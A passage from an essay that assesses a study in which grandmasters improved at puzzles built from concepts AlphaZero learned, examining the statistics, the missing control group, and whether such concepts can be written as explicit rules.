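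Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because this mix of gains and losses implies at least 0.3. Even with a standard error of 0.3, the average gain would be more than twice the error.

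A larger problem is the lack of a control group. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the two tests, which prevents a deliberate difference in difficulty, but with four puzzles per concept, one set could still be easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have learned a general lesson, such as "look for a quiet move that seems wrong", instead of the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas anyway. They did include a control for the early version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when it trained on random positions. Similarly, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions.

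### What is lost without a rule

If the gains are real, people can learn from an AI system without a readable rule. But a test of Michie's ultra-strong criterion would also include a group that gets an explanation, and the chess study has only a group that learns from examples. So we can't tell whether a good sentence explaining the idea would have taught the grandmasters more.

Schut and colleagues tried to describe one concept, writing that it "seems to exploit tactical motifs" based on the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have moved it immediately. The pawn move weakens the black king enough for White to give up the queen later. In another puzzle, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The description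 fits both puzzles, but it would also fit many ordinary plans, and the researchers say it is not clear exactly what the two have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

Familiar vocabulary may not be enough to describe the ideas a chess network learns. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) identified human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from the early layers of a chess network, but only 50% to 65% from deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain new ideas, or they may hold the human concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

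Without a statement of the idea, a grandmaster can pass it on only by showing more puzzles. Nobody can check whether two grandmasters learned the same idea, since different ideas can lead to the same move. Grandmasters can dispute a single move by playing it out, but they can't identify a wrong condition in the idea or say where it stops applying.

These losses are bearable in chess because a player who relies on a bad idea eventually loses games. If a bank trained its loan officers on a hundred solved cases, their decisions might match its model's, but they could not tell a refused applicant which fact mattered. Experience also wouldn't correct a bad idea as it does in chess, because an applicant who is refused a loan can't show that they would have repaid it.

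Researchers could still try to turn the chess concepts into rules. They could ask the grandmasters to write down what they think each concept is, then give the puzzles to a larger group of strong players and the written sentences to only half of them. If the players given a sentence solved more new puzzles than the others, that sentence would be worth keeping, and other players could then look for positions where it fails.
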